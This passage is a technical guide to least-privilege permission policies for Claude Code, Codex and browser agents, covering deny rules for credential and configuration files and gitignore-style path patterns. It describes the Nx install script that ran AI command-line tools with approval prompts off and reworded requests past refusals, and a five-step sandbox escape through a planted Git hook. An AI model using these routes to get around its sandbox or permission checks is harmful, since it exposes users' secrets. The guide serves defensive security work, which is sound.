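# Least-privilege policies for coding and browser agents: which resources to deny and how to write rules over file paths

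## What an agent can reach, and what a permission policy does

A coding agent is a language model that works on a software project by reading files, editing them and running commands. A browser agent works on web pages by clicking and typing. Unless something limits them, both can reach whatever the person they act for can reach, including files, keys and logged-in accounts. A permission policy is a set of rules that determine which actions an agent may take. A least-privilege policy permits only what the task needs. For example, it would let an agent repairing a unit test use the source code and the test program, but not the key to the production server.

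A model only produces text. A second program, the harness, turns some of that text into action. Anthropic's documentation describes its coding agent, Claude Code, as the harness and Claude as the model inside it. The harness offers the model a list of tools, such as one that reads a file and one that runs a shell command. The model replies with a tool call, which is a request to use a tool with particular inputs, and the harness carries out the call or refuses it. The model never acts on the machine directly, as the University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* (2026) points out, so the harness can apply a permission policy to each request before executing it.

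### One request, step by step

When a developer opens a terminal in a JavaScript project and asks Claude Code to "fix the failing test", the agent works through a loop. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides this loop into gathering context, taking action and verifying the results.

The model needs to find out which test fails, so its first tool call is a request to run the shell command `npm test`. (npm is a JavaScript package manager, and this command runs whatever test program the project has configured.) The harness checks the call against its rules. If no rule allows or denies the call and Claude Code is in Manual mode, the developer sees a prompt with the command, a short description, and options to approve it once, approve it and stop being asked, or refuse it.

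If the developer approves, the harness starts a shell, the shell starts npm, npm starts the test program, and the test program loads the project's tests along with any outside packages they use. All of these processes run under the developer's account. When one of them opens a file, the operating system checks whether that account may open it, regardless of whether a language model chose the command. So the test program can read the developer's SSH key, which gives access to remote servers, as easily as it reads the tests. According to Anthropic's security documentation, Claude Code in Manual mode prompts the user before its file tools go outside the folder where the session began, but a shell command that the user approves can still write anywhere the user's account can.

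The model receives the test output and issues calls to read and then edit the source file. For these calls, the harness opens the file itself, again under the developer's account. The agent then runs `npm test` again to verify the repair. If the developer chose "don't ask again" the first time, this run starts without a prompt because Claude Code has saved a rule for the command. According to Anthropic, that rule also applies in future sessions anywhere in the same repository. But the agent may have rewritten the tests since the first run, so the same command can now execute code that nobody has read.

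A coding agent may act without asking the user for approval. Claude Code sessions in the terminal and VS Code now start in auto mode by default, where a separate classifier model reviews actions instead of the user. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that its coding agent, Codex, instead runs local commands by default within limits that the operating system enforces and that test runners and package managers inherit. Both agents have the developer's own permissions, except those that a rule or limit removes.

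### Routes to files, and to logged-in accounts

The agent in that session could reach a file in two ways. The first was through the harness's own file tools, which in Claude Code are Read, Edit, Write, Grep (which searches file contents) and Glob (which searches file names). These run inside the harness, so the harness receives the path the model has asked for before it opens anything. The second was through the shell, by way of a command or any process that the command starts. In this case the harness has only the text of the command, and `npm test` doesn't show which files the tests will open.

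The University of Vermont warns that a control on one route does not automatically cover the other. In Claude Code, a rule that denies reading a path applies to the file tools and also to shell commands that Claude Code recognises as file commands, such as `cat` and `head`. It does not apply to a Python or Node script that opens the file itself, or to a recursive search that includes the file without naming it. UT Austin's course slides, *Permissions and sandboxing*, list `cat` as a way around such a rule, but Anthropic's current documentation contradicts them.

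Suppose a project keeps its database password in a file called `.env`, and the developer denies the agent access to that file. The tests still load `.env` because they need the database. If a failing test prints its connection settings, the password reaches the model in the test output, even though every check on the deny rule worked as designed.

A browser agent inherits the user's logged-in sessions. When a person logs in to a website, the site typically gives the browser a cookie, which the browser attaches to later requests as proof of who is asking. An agent that drives the same browser sends the same cookies, so a mail provider or bank treats its requests as the person's own. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives an example on GitLab, a site that hosts code, in which the user asks the agent to comment on issue 745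 that the work is done. The agent only needs to open that issue and write in its comment box, but it also gets access to everything else the user can reach in GitLab and in the rest of the browser session.

### Three old principles and a confused compiler

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles for systems that guard stored information. Three of them apply directly to agent policies.

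Least privilege means that every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". For example, a coding agent that is fixing a test is allowed to write in the project folder but nowhere else in the home directory.

Under fail-safe defaults, a system refuses any access that nobody has permitted. In a coding session, the harness refuses the model's request for a file that no rule mentions. Saltzer and Schroeder argue for this default because it makes mistakes easier to notice. An error in a list of permissions tends to cause a refusal, which somebody soon notices, whereas an error in a list of prohibitions, such as a misspelt deny rule for `.env`, tends to leave access open, and normal use may never reveal it.

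Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object. In a coding session, the rule on `.env` must therefore apply whether the Read tool, a shell command or the test program opens the file. The password example above is a failure of this principle. Saltzer and Schroeder also tell designers to be sceptical of schemes that store the result of an earlier check, and a saved "don't ask again" is close to that.

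They offered the principles as warnings, not absolute rules. Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to an ordinary program. A phone app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs before anyone installs it. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an agent gets its purpose from an instruction, and the next instruction may change it.

The fourth idea comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler had a special licence to write to its home directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. The company's billing records were in the same directory, and a user gave the compiler the name of the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because of the compiler's licence, and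 the debugging output replaced the billing records. The compiler had authority from both its licence and its user, but no way to specify which one applied to a given file. Hardy calls a program in this position a confused deputy. A coding agent can become one if a downloaded package contains a comment requesting the contents of a file in the user's home directory, and the agent opens the file with the user's authority.

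Hardy considered the obvious fix of having the compiler check for the billing file's name. He objected that the directory held other sensitive files, and asked whether someone would have to modify the compiler for each new one. The same objection applies to any list of denied paths. His solution was the capability, an unforgeable token that identifies a file and grants the right to use it. The compiler would write debugging output only through a token the user supplied. Claude Code's file tools take paths as plain text, so a file's name is still separate from any right to open it.

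### Three sources of harm

A policy has to cover harm from three directions: prompt injection, malicious code that the agent runs, and the agent's own mistakes.

Prompt injection is text in a file, page or message that the model treats as an instruction although the user did not give it. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) relates it to an old weakness of computers, which store code and data in the same memory. Language models blur the distinction between code and data further, because any text they read can drive their plans. Yet an agent cannot ignore all outside instructions. Tool documentation, as Christodorescu and colleagues observe, is supposed to change what an agent does, and the hard part is telling useful guidance from harmful guidance. They also analyse 11 real attacks on agentic systems and list least privilege among the principles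 violated in cases involving Microsoft Copilot and the coding agents Devin and Cursor.

Malicious code can collect keys without deceiving the model. If the code is in a package that the tests load, it runs when the test program loads that package, however sensibly the agent has behaved. Hardy noted in passing that a user who runs a program gives it his authority, and that Trojan horses depend on this.

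An agent can do damage without an attacker, for example by misreading a path and deleting the wrong directory. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) gives unintended file deletion as an example of what broad access can lead to, especially under prompt injection. Saltzer and Schroeder's main reason for least privilege was that it limits the damage from an accident or error.

Mistakes, prompt injection and malicious code call for controls of different strength. A rule that refuses a command by its text will catch many mistakes, since an agent that errs will usually write the command in its ordinary form. UT Austin's slides describe such patterns as guardrails against accidents that provide no security against a determined subprocess. Malicious code inside a running test makes no tool calls for the harness to check, so only a limit on the process itself will stop it. Rules give partial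 protection against injection, which works through the model's tool calls, but the attacker can try to choose a form of the command that the rules don't match.

### Why an instruction is not a rule

It is tempting to deal with all this in a sentence, such as "never read .env", and to put the sentence in the prompt or in CLAUDE.md, the file where a project keeps standing instructions for Claude Code. But that sentence is only more input to the model. Claude treats CLAUDE.md as context and not as enforced configuration, according to Anthropic. Claude Code itself enforces the permission rules, and no wording in a prompt changes what they allow. The sentence makes the model less likely to ask for the file; the rule determines what happens if it asks anyway. (Some files look like rules and are not. Claude Code ignores a `.claudeignore` file, and Anthropic tells users to move its entries into deny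 rules.)

Christodorescu and colleagues argue that training or telling a model never to do something gives only a statistical guarantee, which depends on the input and the surrounding context. That isn't enough against attackers, because even if a check refuses correctly 99% of the time, they can search for inputs that fall in the other 1%. An injected instruction also reaches the model as text, just as "never read .env" does, so both can influence the same decision. The harness enforces a deny rule regardless of what the model decides.

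The same argument applies to auto mode, because its classifier is also a model and can be wrong in the same way. The user's explicit ask and deny rules still apply there. Instructions are still worth writing because they reduce the number of refused calls and can express wishes that path rules cannot, such as keeping the public interface unchanged during the repair.

### A first policy

Claude Code has three kinds of rule. An allow rule lets a matching call run without a prompt, an ask rule holds it for the user's approval, and a deny rule refuses it. Docker's *Permissions* describes the same three outcomes for another product, though Docker checks allow rules before ask rules and Claude Code does the reverse. A short policy for the failing test might look like this in Claude Code's settings file:

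```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "allow": ["Bash(npm test)"],
    "ask":   ["Bash(git push *)"],
    "deny":  ["Read(./.env)", "Read(~/.ssh/**)"]
  }
}
```

`Bash` is the shell tool. The allow rule has no wildcard, so it covers only that exact command. The ask rule covers `git push` with any arguments, which uploads work to a shared repository. The deny rules cover the project's password file and everything at any depth in the folder where SSH keys are usually stored. Claude Code checks deny rules first, so allow rules can't override them.

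Under this policy, both test runs go ahead without a prompt, a push needs the developer's approval, and a Read call on an SSH key fails. The edit to the source file matches no rule, so the outcome depends on the session's mode. Manual mode prompts the developer. The policy is therefore a list of exceptions to a default, and the default matters as much as the list. The first line is the weak point because `npm test` starts processes that neither deny rule covers, so the tests can still open `.env` and the SSH keys unless the operating system stops them.

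## Which files and local resources to deny a coding agent

The policy for the failing test named two secrets, the project's `.env` file and the folder of SSH keys. A developer's computer holds many other things that an agent doesn't need for fixing a test. Some are dangerous to read, such as keys and passwords, which anyone with a copy can use. Others are dangerous to write, because another program will later run them or load its settings from them. A policy should therefore have separate rules for reading and writing. For example, an agent can usually read a project's Git configuration without harm, but changing that file can make Git start a program.

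An inventory should cover the home folder (including hidden files), the project folder, the environment variables in the terminal where the agent starts, and the local services that programs on the machine can connect to. For each item, it should note what someone could do with a copy and which program would act on an altered version. The table gives such an inventory for a typical developer machine, though exact locations vary by operating system and tool.

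| Resource | Harm from reading | Harm from writing | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSH keys and settings (`~/.ssh`) | Login to servers and code hosts as the user | SSH can run a program that the settings name | Deny both |
| Cloud credentials (`~/.aws`, `~/.azure`, `~/.config/gcloud`) | Control of the user's cloud account | Later commands can go to the wrong account | Deny both |
| Kubernetes configuration (`~/.kube`) | Control of server clusters | The `kubectl` tool can run a program that the file names | Deny both |
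| `.env` files | The project's passwords and service keys | Tests can connect to the wrong database | Deny both |
| `.netrc` | Passwords for the hosts it lists | Failed logins, or logins to someone else's account | Deny both |
| Package-registry and GitHub tokens (`~/.npmrc`, `~/.config/gh`) | Private repositories; the right to publish packages | Installs can come from another registry | Deny both |
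| Keychains | Saved passwords, once the user has unlocked the store | Lost or replaced logins | Deny both, and deny the commands that query them |
| Browser profiles | Cookies and saved logins | Changed browser settings | Deny both |
| Shell history | Secrets that the user typed into commands | A planted command that the user may recall and run | Deny both |
| Git hooks and configuration | Usually little | Git runs a program of the writer's choice | Allow reading, deny writing |
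| Editor tasks and settings (`.vscode`, `.idea`) | Usually little | The editor runs commands | Allow reading, deny writing |
| Shell start-up files (`~/.zshrc`, `~/.bashrc`) | Any tokens the user has put there | Commands run in every new terminal | Deny writing; deny reading if they hold tokens |
| CI workflows (`.github/workflows`) | Usually little | Commands run on a build server that holds secrets | Allow reading, ask before writing |
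| Virtual-environment interpreters (`.venv`) | None | The editor runs a replaced interpreter | Allow reading, deny writing |
| The agent's own settings (`.claude`, `.codex`) | Any stored login | The agent gains permissions | Deny writing; deny reading of stored logins |
| Environment variables | Tokens and passwords | Child processes may run a different program | Remove secrets before the command starts |
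| Docker socket | Any file on the machine, through the Docker service | The same | Block the connection |
| ssh-agent socket | Logins with the user's keys, without the key files | The same | Block the connection |
| Process information and memory | Secrets inside running programs | Changed behaviour of a running program | Hide other processes from the agent's commands |

### Secrets to keep unread

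Most of these secrets are stored as plain text in the home folder, at the paths where their tools look for them. Cloud command-line tools store keys that let whoever holds them start, read or delete whatever the user can. The Kubernetes configuration holds the addresses of server clusters and the credentials for managing them. `.netrc`, an old format that tools such as curl and Git still support, lists host names with logins and passwords. Package managers store a registry token, and a package maintainer's token may include the right to publish new versions.

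`.env` is harder to deny than the rest because it sits inside the project, among files the agent has to read, so a rule for the home folder doesn't cover it. Projects also tend to have several variants, such as `.env.local`, and a harmless `.env.example` that the agent may need, so the rule has to cover `.env` and its variants without blocking `.env.example`.

The policy should deny access to shell history, which records commands as typed, including any passwords or tokens in them. It should also deny access to browser profiles, which contain the user's cookies and saved logins. A keychain is encrypted, and programs usually reach it through a system service. Once the user has unlocked it, a command may be able to get a saved password from that service, so the policy should deny the commands that query the service as well as access to the keychain file.

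Letting an agent read a secret does some harm even if nobody is attacking. The harness sends what the agent reads to the model, which usually runs on the provider's servers, and the same text may stay in session logs. If the agent later follows an injected instruction, it can repeat the secret in a web request or a commit.

Letting the agent write to several of these files is also dangerous, because SSH, `kubectl` and the AWS command-line tool all accept settings that name a program to run during login. If a developer lets the agent write to `~/.kube` so that `kubectl` can save its state, the agent can also choose which program `kubectl` runs.

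### The theft through the Nx packages

In August 2025 an attacker stole secrets of this kind from people who installed Nx, a JavaScript build tool with about 6 million installs a week. Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity* (2025), the Nx team's account, reports that on 26 August the attacker published malicious versions of several Nx packages, which stayed on the npm registry for four hours. npm runs a package's install script during installation, so a victim didn't need to start Nx. The script collected environment variables and tokens for GitHub and npm, then uploaded them to public repositories it created in the victims' GitHub accounts.

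The script also looked for AI command-line tools, which the cloud security company Wiz identifies in *s1ngularity's Aftermath* as Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. When the script found one, it started the tool with approval prompts turned off and asked it to list files that might hold secrets.

Wiz counted over 1,700 users whose secrets became public and over 2,000 distinct, verified secrets. GitGuardian, a company that searches public code for leaked credentials, counted 2,349 distinct secrets in 1,079 repositories (*The Nx s1ngularity Attack*, 2025). About half still worked when GitGuardian checked.

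The attacker then used the stolen GitHub tokens to make victims' private repositories public. Wiz reports that this second leak exposed over 6,700 repositories from at least 480 accounts, while GitGuardian reports 10,767 repositories. Neither company explains the difference. Tokens from developers' own machines exposed far more than those machines held. GitGuardian found 82,901 secrets in the newly public repositories, of which 11,168 were valid. According to Wiz, almost 90% of the GitHub tokens exposed in the first leak still worked more than 24 hours after GitHub had removed the repositories that contained them.

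Ordinary code had already taken the tokens from known places, and the AI tools added little to the theft. GitGuardian found that the script targeted an AI tool on 366 systems, and that 95 of them ended up with the requested list of files. Wiz found that the AI search led to stolen data in under a quarter of cases, and that the roughly 20,000 files taken this way contained fewer than 100 distinct valid secrets.

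Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests, and Wiz observed that refusals varied with the attacker's wording. Almost a quarter of the Gemini attempts failed because the tool was restricted to the workspace by default. That restriction held even though the script had turned off the approval prompts, and rewording the request would not have lifted it.

The install script opened files itself, so a deny rule on an agent's file tools would not have stopped it. An operating-system sandbox around the installation could have stopped much of what the script did, if the sandbox had also withheld the credential files and environment variables. Strumpflohner recommends keeping less on the machine by using a credential manager, avoiding plain-text tokens in configuration files, and regularly checking what is there. This also protects against programs that no agent started.

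### Files that other programs run later

A sandbox that confines writes to the project folder seems to confine their effects as well. It doesn't, because programs outside the sandbox read the same folder. Take a Git hook, which is a script that Git runs at a fixed moment, such as just before it records a commit. In a sandbox without special protection for hooks, an attack could go like this:

1. The sandbox lets the agent's commands write anywhere in the project folder and nowhere else.
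2. A prompt injection leads the agent to write a hook into the project's `.git` folder. The operating system checks the location of the write, finds it inside the project, and allows it.
3. The command ends, and the limits on its process end with it. The hook stays on the disk as an ordinary file, with nothing to mark it as the work of a sandboxed process.
4. Later, the developer commits some work from a terminal or through the editor. The sandbox doesn't apply to this Git process, because the developer's own programs started it.
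5. Git runs the hook. The hook inherits Git's access, which is the developer's own, so it can read the SSH keys and connect to any server.

No process exceeded its limits at any step. Git acted as a confused deputy.

The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* describes July 2026 findings by the company Pillar Security, which escaped the sandboxes of Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In each case, the agent wrote a file that a trusted program outside the sandbox later ran. The Next Web reports that three vendors issued patches and that Google downgraded the two findings about its own products.

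The policy can block the write, or the developer can run the other programs inside the same boundary as the agent. Putting only the agent in a container is not enough if an editor on the host opens the same project folder. OpenAI's example development container avoids this by having VS Code reopen the project inside the container, where the editor's tasks and extensions have the same limited access as the agent.

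In its January 2026 sandboxing guidance, NVIDIA's AI Red Team lists two write controls as mandatory against prompt injection. The first blocks writes outside the workspace, and the second blocks writes to configuration files wherever they are. The second control covers the files below, which differ in who runs them and how easily a developer would notice a change.

**Git.** Git's configuration is a danger, like hooks, because it can name programs for Git to run. A rule for the `.git` folder may not protect these files, since `.git` is sometimes a text file that points to a folder elsewhere. Codex makes both the pointer file and the folder read-only, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Git also recognises a repository by certain files, including one called `HEAD`. If a command created these at the top of the project, Git could treat the project folder itself as a repository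 and read its configuration from there. Anthropic says that Claude Code's sandbox denies writes to these files too, and on Linux deletes some of them if they appear while a command is running.

**Editors.** VS Code can run tasks defined in a project file, sometimes as soon as someone opens the folder. OpenSourceMalware's *Mini Shai-Hulud weaponizes tasks.json files* describes a worm that planted such a file in up to fifty branches of every repository it could reach from a victim's GitHub account. The worm also planted a Claude Code settings file with a hook that runs a command when a session starts. Because these files arrive with the project, a rule against agent writes wouldn't protect the next developer who downloads one of these repositories. That developer has to inspect the files before telling the editor or the agent to trust the folder.

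**Shell start-up files** run whenever a new terminal opens. The Nx malware added a shutdown command to `~/.bashrc` and `~/.zshrc`, so that opening a terminal would turn off the machine. A sandbox that confines writes to the workspace already protects these files, which are normally outside it, unless the user has made the home folder or a collection of personal settings files the workspace. Changes to other settings in the home folder can do harm without running anything. NVIDIA points out that changed addresses in `~/.gitconfig` or `~/.curlrc` can send sensitive data to an attacker's server.

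**CI workflows.** CI (continuous integration) automatically builds and tests a project on a server, often with access to publishing or deployment secrets. The Nx attack began with a CI workflow. Strumpflohner explains that the attacker exploited a flaw in it to get a GitHub token, then created a branch that replaced the legitimate CI script with a malicious one. When the publishing workflow ran that branch, the script stole the npm token. An agent often has good reason to edit workflow files, so an ask rule suits them better than a deny rule. An edit takes effect only after someone pushes it, so the developer has a second chance to catch it.

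**Virtual environments.** A Python virtual environment is a folder, often called `.venv`, that holds a project's packages and a copy of, or link to, the Python interpreter. Editors run that interpreter to analyse the code, so an agent that can replace it can choose a program for the editor to run. If the policy denies writes to the folder, the agent can't install packages there, and the developer must install them or keep a separate environment for the agent.

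**The agent's own settings** need guarding because, according to Anthropic, a command that could edit them could grant itself permissions, or add a hook or MCP server (a helper program that offers the agent extra tools) that Claude Code then runs outside the sandbox. One successful write would undo the rest of the policy in the next session.

A deny list can't be complete. OpenAI's permissions documentation warns that later tools or users may run scripts, build steps and package-manager hooks outside the original sandbox. The developer has asked the agent to write much of this code, so a policy can't deny write access to the project's source files. But it can deny writes where a person is unlikely to see the change. Git doesn't track the contents of `.git`, and most projects tell it to ignore `.venv`, so changes there don't appear in a code review. A policy should firmly deny writes to both.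 Changes to a build script do appear in a code review, but the review only helps if the developer reads them before running the script.

### Resources that are not ordinary files

Many developers put tokens in environment variables, which are named values that a process passes to the processes it starts. If a developer sets `GITHUB_TOKEN` in a terminal and starts the agent there, the harness receives a copy. The shell, npm and the tests also receive one unless something removes it. Path rules don't apply because a process can read the variable without opening a file. The Nx script collected environment variables partly for this reason.

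Removing an environment variable before a command starts keeps the command from reading the secret in it. Claude Code's sandbox unsets the variables that the user lists for denial, and a separate setting, `CLAUDE_CODE_SUBPROCESS_ENV_SCRUB`, strips credentials from the environment of every process Claude Code starts, sandboxed or not. A command that needs to log in can sometimes receive a placeholder instead of the real credential. The cloud version of OpenAI's Codex makes secrets available while a set-up script installs the project's dependencies, then removes them before the agent starts.

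Docker, which runs programs in containers, accepts commands from other programs through a socket (a connection point) at `/var/run/docker.sock`. The Docker service usually has full control of the machine and can start a container with access to any of the machine's files, so an agent that can use the socket could read `~/.ssh` through Docker even if a rule denies the agent access to that directory. Anthropic therefore warns that allowing this socket through the sandbox "effectively grants access to the host system".

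The ssh-agent program, which is unrelated to AI agents, keeps SSH keys unlocked in its memory and uses them to log in on behalf of other programs. A process that reaches its socket can't copy the keys but can use them for as long as the connection lasts, so denying only the key files prevents theft of the keys without preventing their use. Blocking both the files and the socket stops Git from connecting to remote repositories over SSH, as Anthropic's troubleshooting notes confirm.

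A running program also holds secrets in memory, which another process of the same user can inspect under some system settings. Linux lists the environment variables each process started with in files under `/proc`, so a token missing from the agent's own command may still be visible in a neighbouring process. Claude Code's Linux sandbox normally gives commands a fresh `/proc` that hides other processes. The `enableWeakerNestedSandbox` setting, intended for use inside containers, removes this protection, and Anthropic advises using it only where the container already provides the isolation the user needs. The safeguard for commands outside the sandbox is much weaker. Anthropic says that in Manual mode, Claude Code asks before running a form of `ps` (the command that lists processes) that could print their environment variables.

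### What Claude Code and Codex protect by default

Claude Code and Codex protect configuration much better than secrets. The table compares Claude Code's documentation from October 2026 with Codex's from June and July 2026. For Codex, it covers the standard workspace setting in both the older sandbox modes and the newer permission profiles, which are still in beta.

| | Claude Code's shell sandbox | Codex's workspace sandbox |
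|---|---|---|
| On without set-up | No | Yes |
| Where commands can write | Working folder, a temporary folder, folders the user adds | Workspace and temporary folders |
| Credential files | Readable unless the user denies them | Apparently readable unless the user denies them |
| Read-only inside the workspace | Git hooks and configuration, `.vscode`, `.idea`, shell start-up files, `.mcp.json`, and Claude Code's own settings and extensions | All of `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex` |
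| Exceptions for one protected path | Not possible | Possible in a permission profile, at least for `.codex` |

Anthropic says that Claude Code has "no built-in credential deny list" and that sandboxed commands can read almost the whole computer. By default, the sandbox protects `.vscode` from changes but leaves `~/.aws` readable. OpenAI is less direct, but its built-in `:workspace` profile also appears to allow reading outside the workspace. Its example of a profile that confines reading to the workspace starts from `:workspace` and adds a rule denying the rest of the disk, which would be unnecessary if the built-in profile already did so. OpenAI's examples also add a rule for `.env` files.

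Codex protects more of `.git` than Claude Code does. An agent can't commit from inside Codex's sandbox because recording a commit writes to `.git`, whereas Claude Code leaves most of the folder writable and guards the hooks and configuration. Codex's documented list of protected paths has no editor folders, and OpenAI's sample profile adds an explicit read-only rule for `.devcontainer`. Codex protects `.agents` and `.codex` only when each "exists as a directory". This may leave a gap in a project that doesn't have these folders yet, which a user could close by creating empty ones. On Linux, Claude Code protects missing files by putting an empty read-only placeholder at the path while a command runs.

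Neither list includes CI workflows or virtual environments, so users of either product have to add them. Users who write a Codex profile from scratch also lose the built-in protections, so OpenAI recommends extending `:workspace` instead.

Claude Code has a second list of protected paths in its permission system, which includes `.git` and `.claude` and governs what Claude Code approves before a tool runs. That matters because the sandbox covers only shell commands. The same split creates a trap for anyone denying access to secrets. An entry in the sandbox's own `denyRead` or credentials settings stops shell commands but not the Read tool. A Read deny rule in the permission settings stops the Read tool, and Claude Code also adds it to the sandbox's limits when the sandbox is on. The permission rule is therefore the better place to start:

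```json
{
  "sandbox": { "enabled": true },
  "permissions": {
    "ask":  ["Edit(.github/workflows/**)"],
    "deny": [
      "Read(~/.ssh/**)",
      "Read(~/.aws/**)",
      "Read(~/.kube/**)",
      "Read(~/.netrc)",
      "Read(~/.npmrc)",
      "Read(~/.config/gh/**)",
      "Read(.env)",
      "Edit(.venv/**)"
    ]
  }
}
```

With these settings, the test program from the first policy can no longer open the SSH keys. It can't open `.env` either, so tests that need a database will fail until the developer supplies a password another way, preferably one for a throwaway test database. The ask rule is weaker than the deny rules because a script that changes a workflow file on its own would not trigger a prompt.

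Listing folders one by one also misses any the user forgot, such as the browser profile and shell history here. Claude Code's `permissions.blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories` setting blocks sandboxed commands from reading the home folder, with certain exceptions, and the Codex profile that denies the rest of the disk has a similar effect. Either one replaces most of the home-folder entries, but `.env` still needs its own rule because it is in the folder the agent is supposed to read.

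## How a path pattern selects files

The last policy denied `Read(.env)` and `Read(~/.ssh/**)`. Each rule contains a pattern rather than a list of files, and Claude Code refuses to read any path that matches the pattern.

A pattern's anchor and glob determine which files it selects. The anchor is the directory from which Claude Code resolves the pattern. The glob is the part with wildcards, and it specifies which paths below the anchor match.

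### Wildcards and depth

A path is a series of names separated by slashes. For example, `services/api/.env` consists of two folder names and a file name. Claude Code's Read and Edit rules match such paths with the syntax of gitignore, the format in which a project lists files that Git should leave out of version control. The main wildcards are:

- `*` stands for any run of characters within one name, including none. It doesn't cross a slash, so `logs/*.txt` matches `logs/today.txt` but not `logs/old/today.txt`.
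- `**` stands for any number of folders, including none, so `logs/**/*.txt` matches both of those files. At the end of a pattern, `/**` covers everything below the folder.
- `?` stands for one character, and square brackets list the choices for one character. `key[12].pem` matches `key1.pem` and `key2.pem`.

A file name without a slash matches at any depth below the anchor, so `Read(.env)` and `Read(**/.env)` are equivalent, as Anthropic notes. Adding a folder name limits the match, so `Read(config/.env)` applies only to the `config` folder directly below the anchor. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* gives `Read(./.env)` as the rule for the `.env` file in the current directory. The policy for the failing test used that form, so it may not cover a second `.env` deeper in the project.

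In gitignore syntax, `*` matches names that begin with a dot, so `Read(*.env)` covers `.env` as well as `prod.env`. Most shells skip those names, so `ls *.env` doesn't list `.env`. In Claude Code's rules for shell commands, such as `Bash(git log *)`, the asterisk instead stands for any text, including spaces and slashes.

A trailing slash in a `.gitignore` file limits the pattern to folders, so `secrets/` matches a folder named `secrets` but not a file with that name. Anthropic's example Read and Edit rules for folders end in `/**` instead, which is the safer form to copy.

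Some folder names contain wildcard characters, such as the `[slug]` that several web frameworks use for pages whose address varies. In gitignore syntax, brackets match any one of the characters inside them, so `Read(app/[slug]/**)` would match a folder called `s` or `g` and miss the one named `[slug]`. A backslash before each bracket makes it literal, and in a JSON settings file the author has to double the backslash. Claude Code escapes these characters itself when a user approves a path through a prompt and chooses "don't ask again", but not in rules that people write by hand. Parentheses need no escaping, so `Edit(./Finance (2024)/**)` works as written.

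According to Anthropic, if a pattern is not valid gitignore syntax, a deny or ask rule still covers the exact path written in the rule, but an allow rule approves nothing.

### Why a deny rule can reach deeper than an allow rule

Claude Code makes an exception for patterns that consist of one folder name followed by `/**`. In a deny or ask rule, `secrets/**` matches a folder called `secrets` at any depth below the current directory. In an allow rule, `src/**` matches only the `src` folder directly inside the current directory.

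Git would match both patterns only from the top folder, because a slash at the start or in the middle of a `.gitignore` pattern has that effect. Someone who learned the syntax from Git will therefore predict correctly which files the allow rule matches but will be wrong about the deny rule.

The difference makes both types of rule err towards refusal. Suppose a project's `vendor` folder holds third-party code with its own `src` folder. A developer who allows `Edit(src/**)` probably means the project's own source code. If the rule matched every `src` folder, the agent could rewrite the third-party code without a prompt. A developer who denies `Read(secrets/**)` probably wants to protect a nested `secrets` folder as well.

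The exception ends as soon as the pattern has a second folder name, as the table shows.

| Pattern | In an allow rule | In a deny or ask rule |
|---|---|---|
| `.env` | Any depth | Any depth |
| `src/**` | Top `src` folder only | Any `src` folder |
| `src/components/**` | That one folder | That one folder |
| `/src/**` | `src` directly below the anchor | `src` directly below the anchor |
| `**/src/**` | Any `src` folder | Any `src` folder |

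Replacing `Read(secrets/**)` with the more precise-looking `Read(config/secrets/**)` therefore removes protection from every other `secrets` folder, including a `config/secrets` deeper in the project. The pattern `**/secrets/**` matches `secrets` folders at any depth in every type of rule, and a colleague can read it correctly without knowing about the exception.

### Four anchors in Claude Code

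The characters at the start of a pattern set its anchor.

| Form | Claude Code measures from | Example | What the example covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| `//path` | The top of the filesystem | `Read(//etc/**)` | Everything in `/etc` |
| `~/path` | The user's home folder | `Read(~/Documents/*.pdf)` | PDF files directly inside `Documents` |
| `/path` | A folder that depends on which settings file holds the rule | `Edit(/docs/**)` in project settings | The `docs` folder of the working directory |
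| `path` or `./path` | The current directory | `Read(src/components/**)` | That folder below the current directory |

In a Read or Edit rule, a path that starts with a single slash is relative to the anchor, not absolute as it is almost everywhere else on a Unix system. The rule `Read(/Users/alice/secrets/**)` is valid, but it applies to a folder called `Users` below the anchor, and that folder probably doesn't exist.

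The anchor for `/path` depends on which settings file contains the rule. In a project's `.claude/settings.json`, the deny rule `Read(/secrets/**)` protects the project's `secrets` folder. A developer might move that rule to `~/.claude/settings.json`, the user's own settings, to protect every project at once. The anchor in that file is `~/.claude`, so the rule now denies access to `~/.claude/secrets` and does not cover the project's folder. The rule is still valid, so there is no error for Claude Code to report.

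For rules in user settings that protect folders in every project, Anthropic recommends patterns that start with `//` or `~/`. If all of a user's projects are in `~/code`, `Read(~/code/**/secrets/**)` covers every `secrets` folder in them. `Read(//**/.env)` covers every `.env` file on the machine. On Windows, Claude Code rewrites `C:\Users\alice` as `/c/Users/alice` before it compares paths, so `//c/**/.env` covers the C drive and `//**/.env` covers all drives.

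An earlier edition of the documentation described `/path` as relative to the project root, and people may still be copying policies based on that description. It is roughly right for project settings but wrong for user settings. It is also not quite right for local settings, which hold one developer's rules for a project in `.claude/settings.local.json`. Claude Code usually keeps this file at the root of the Git repository, but a `/path` rule in it starts from the session's primary working directory, which may be a subfolder. Likewise, in a worktree (a second checked-out copy of a repository), a shared `Edit(/src/**)` rule matches the worktree's own `src`.

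Anthropic explains that Claude Code reads a project's shared settings file from the session's primary working directory, so a team that commits the file at the repository root has to start sessions there. If a developer starts in `services/api` instead, Claude Code doesn't load the shared rules. Even if it did, `Read(.env)` would cover only `services/api` and the folders below it, because a relative pattern doesn't match files in parent directories. Rules that protect a user's credentials are more dependable in user settings, with a `~/` or `//` anchor.

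### Eight rules on one directory tree

Suppose Alice has a project called `shop` and starts Claude Code in its top folder. Her home folder contains these files, among others:

```
/home/alice/
├── .aws/
│   └── credentials
└── code/
    └── shop/
        ├── .env
        ├── .env.local
        ├── .env.example
        ├── prod.env
        ├── secrets/
        │   └── db.txt
        └── services/
            └── api/
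                ├── .env
                └── secrets/
                    └── token.txt
```

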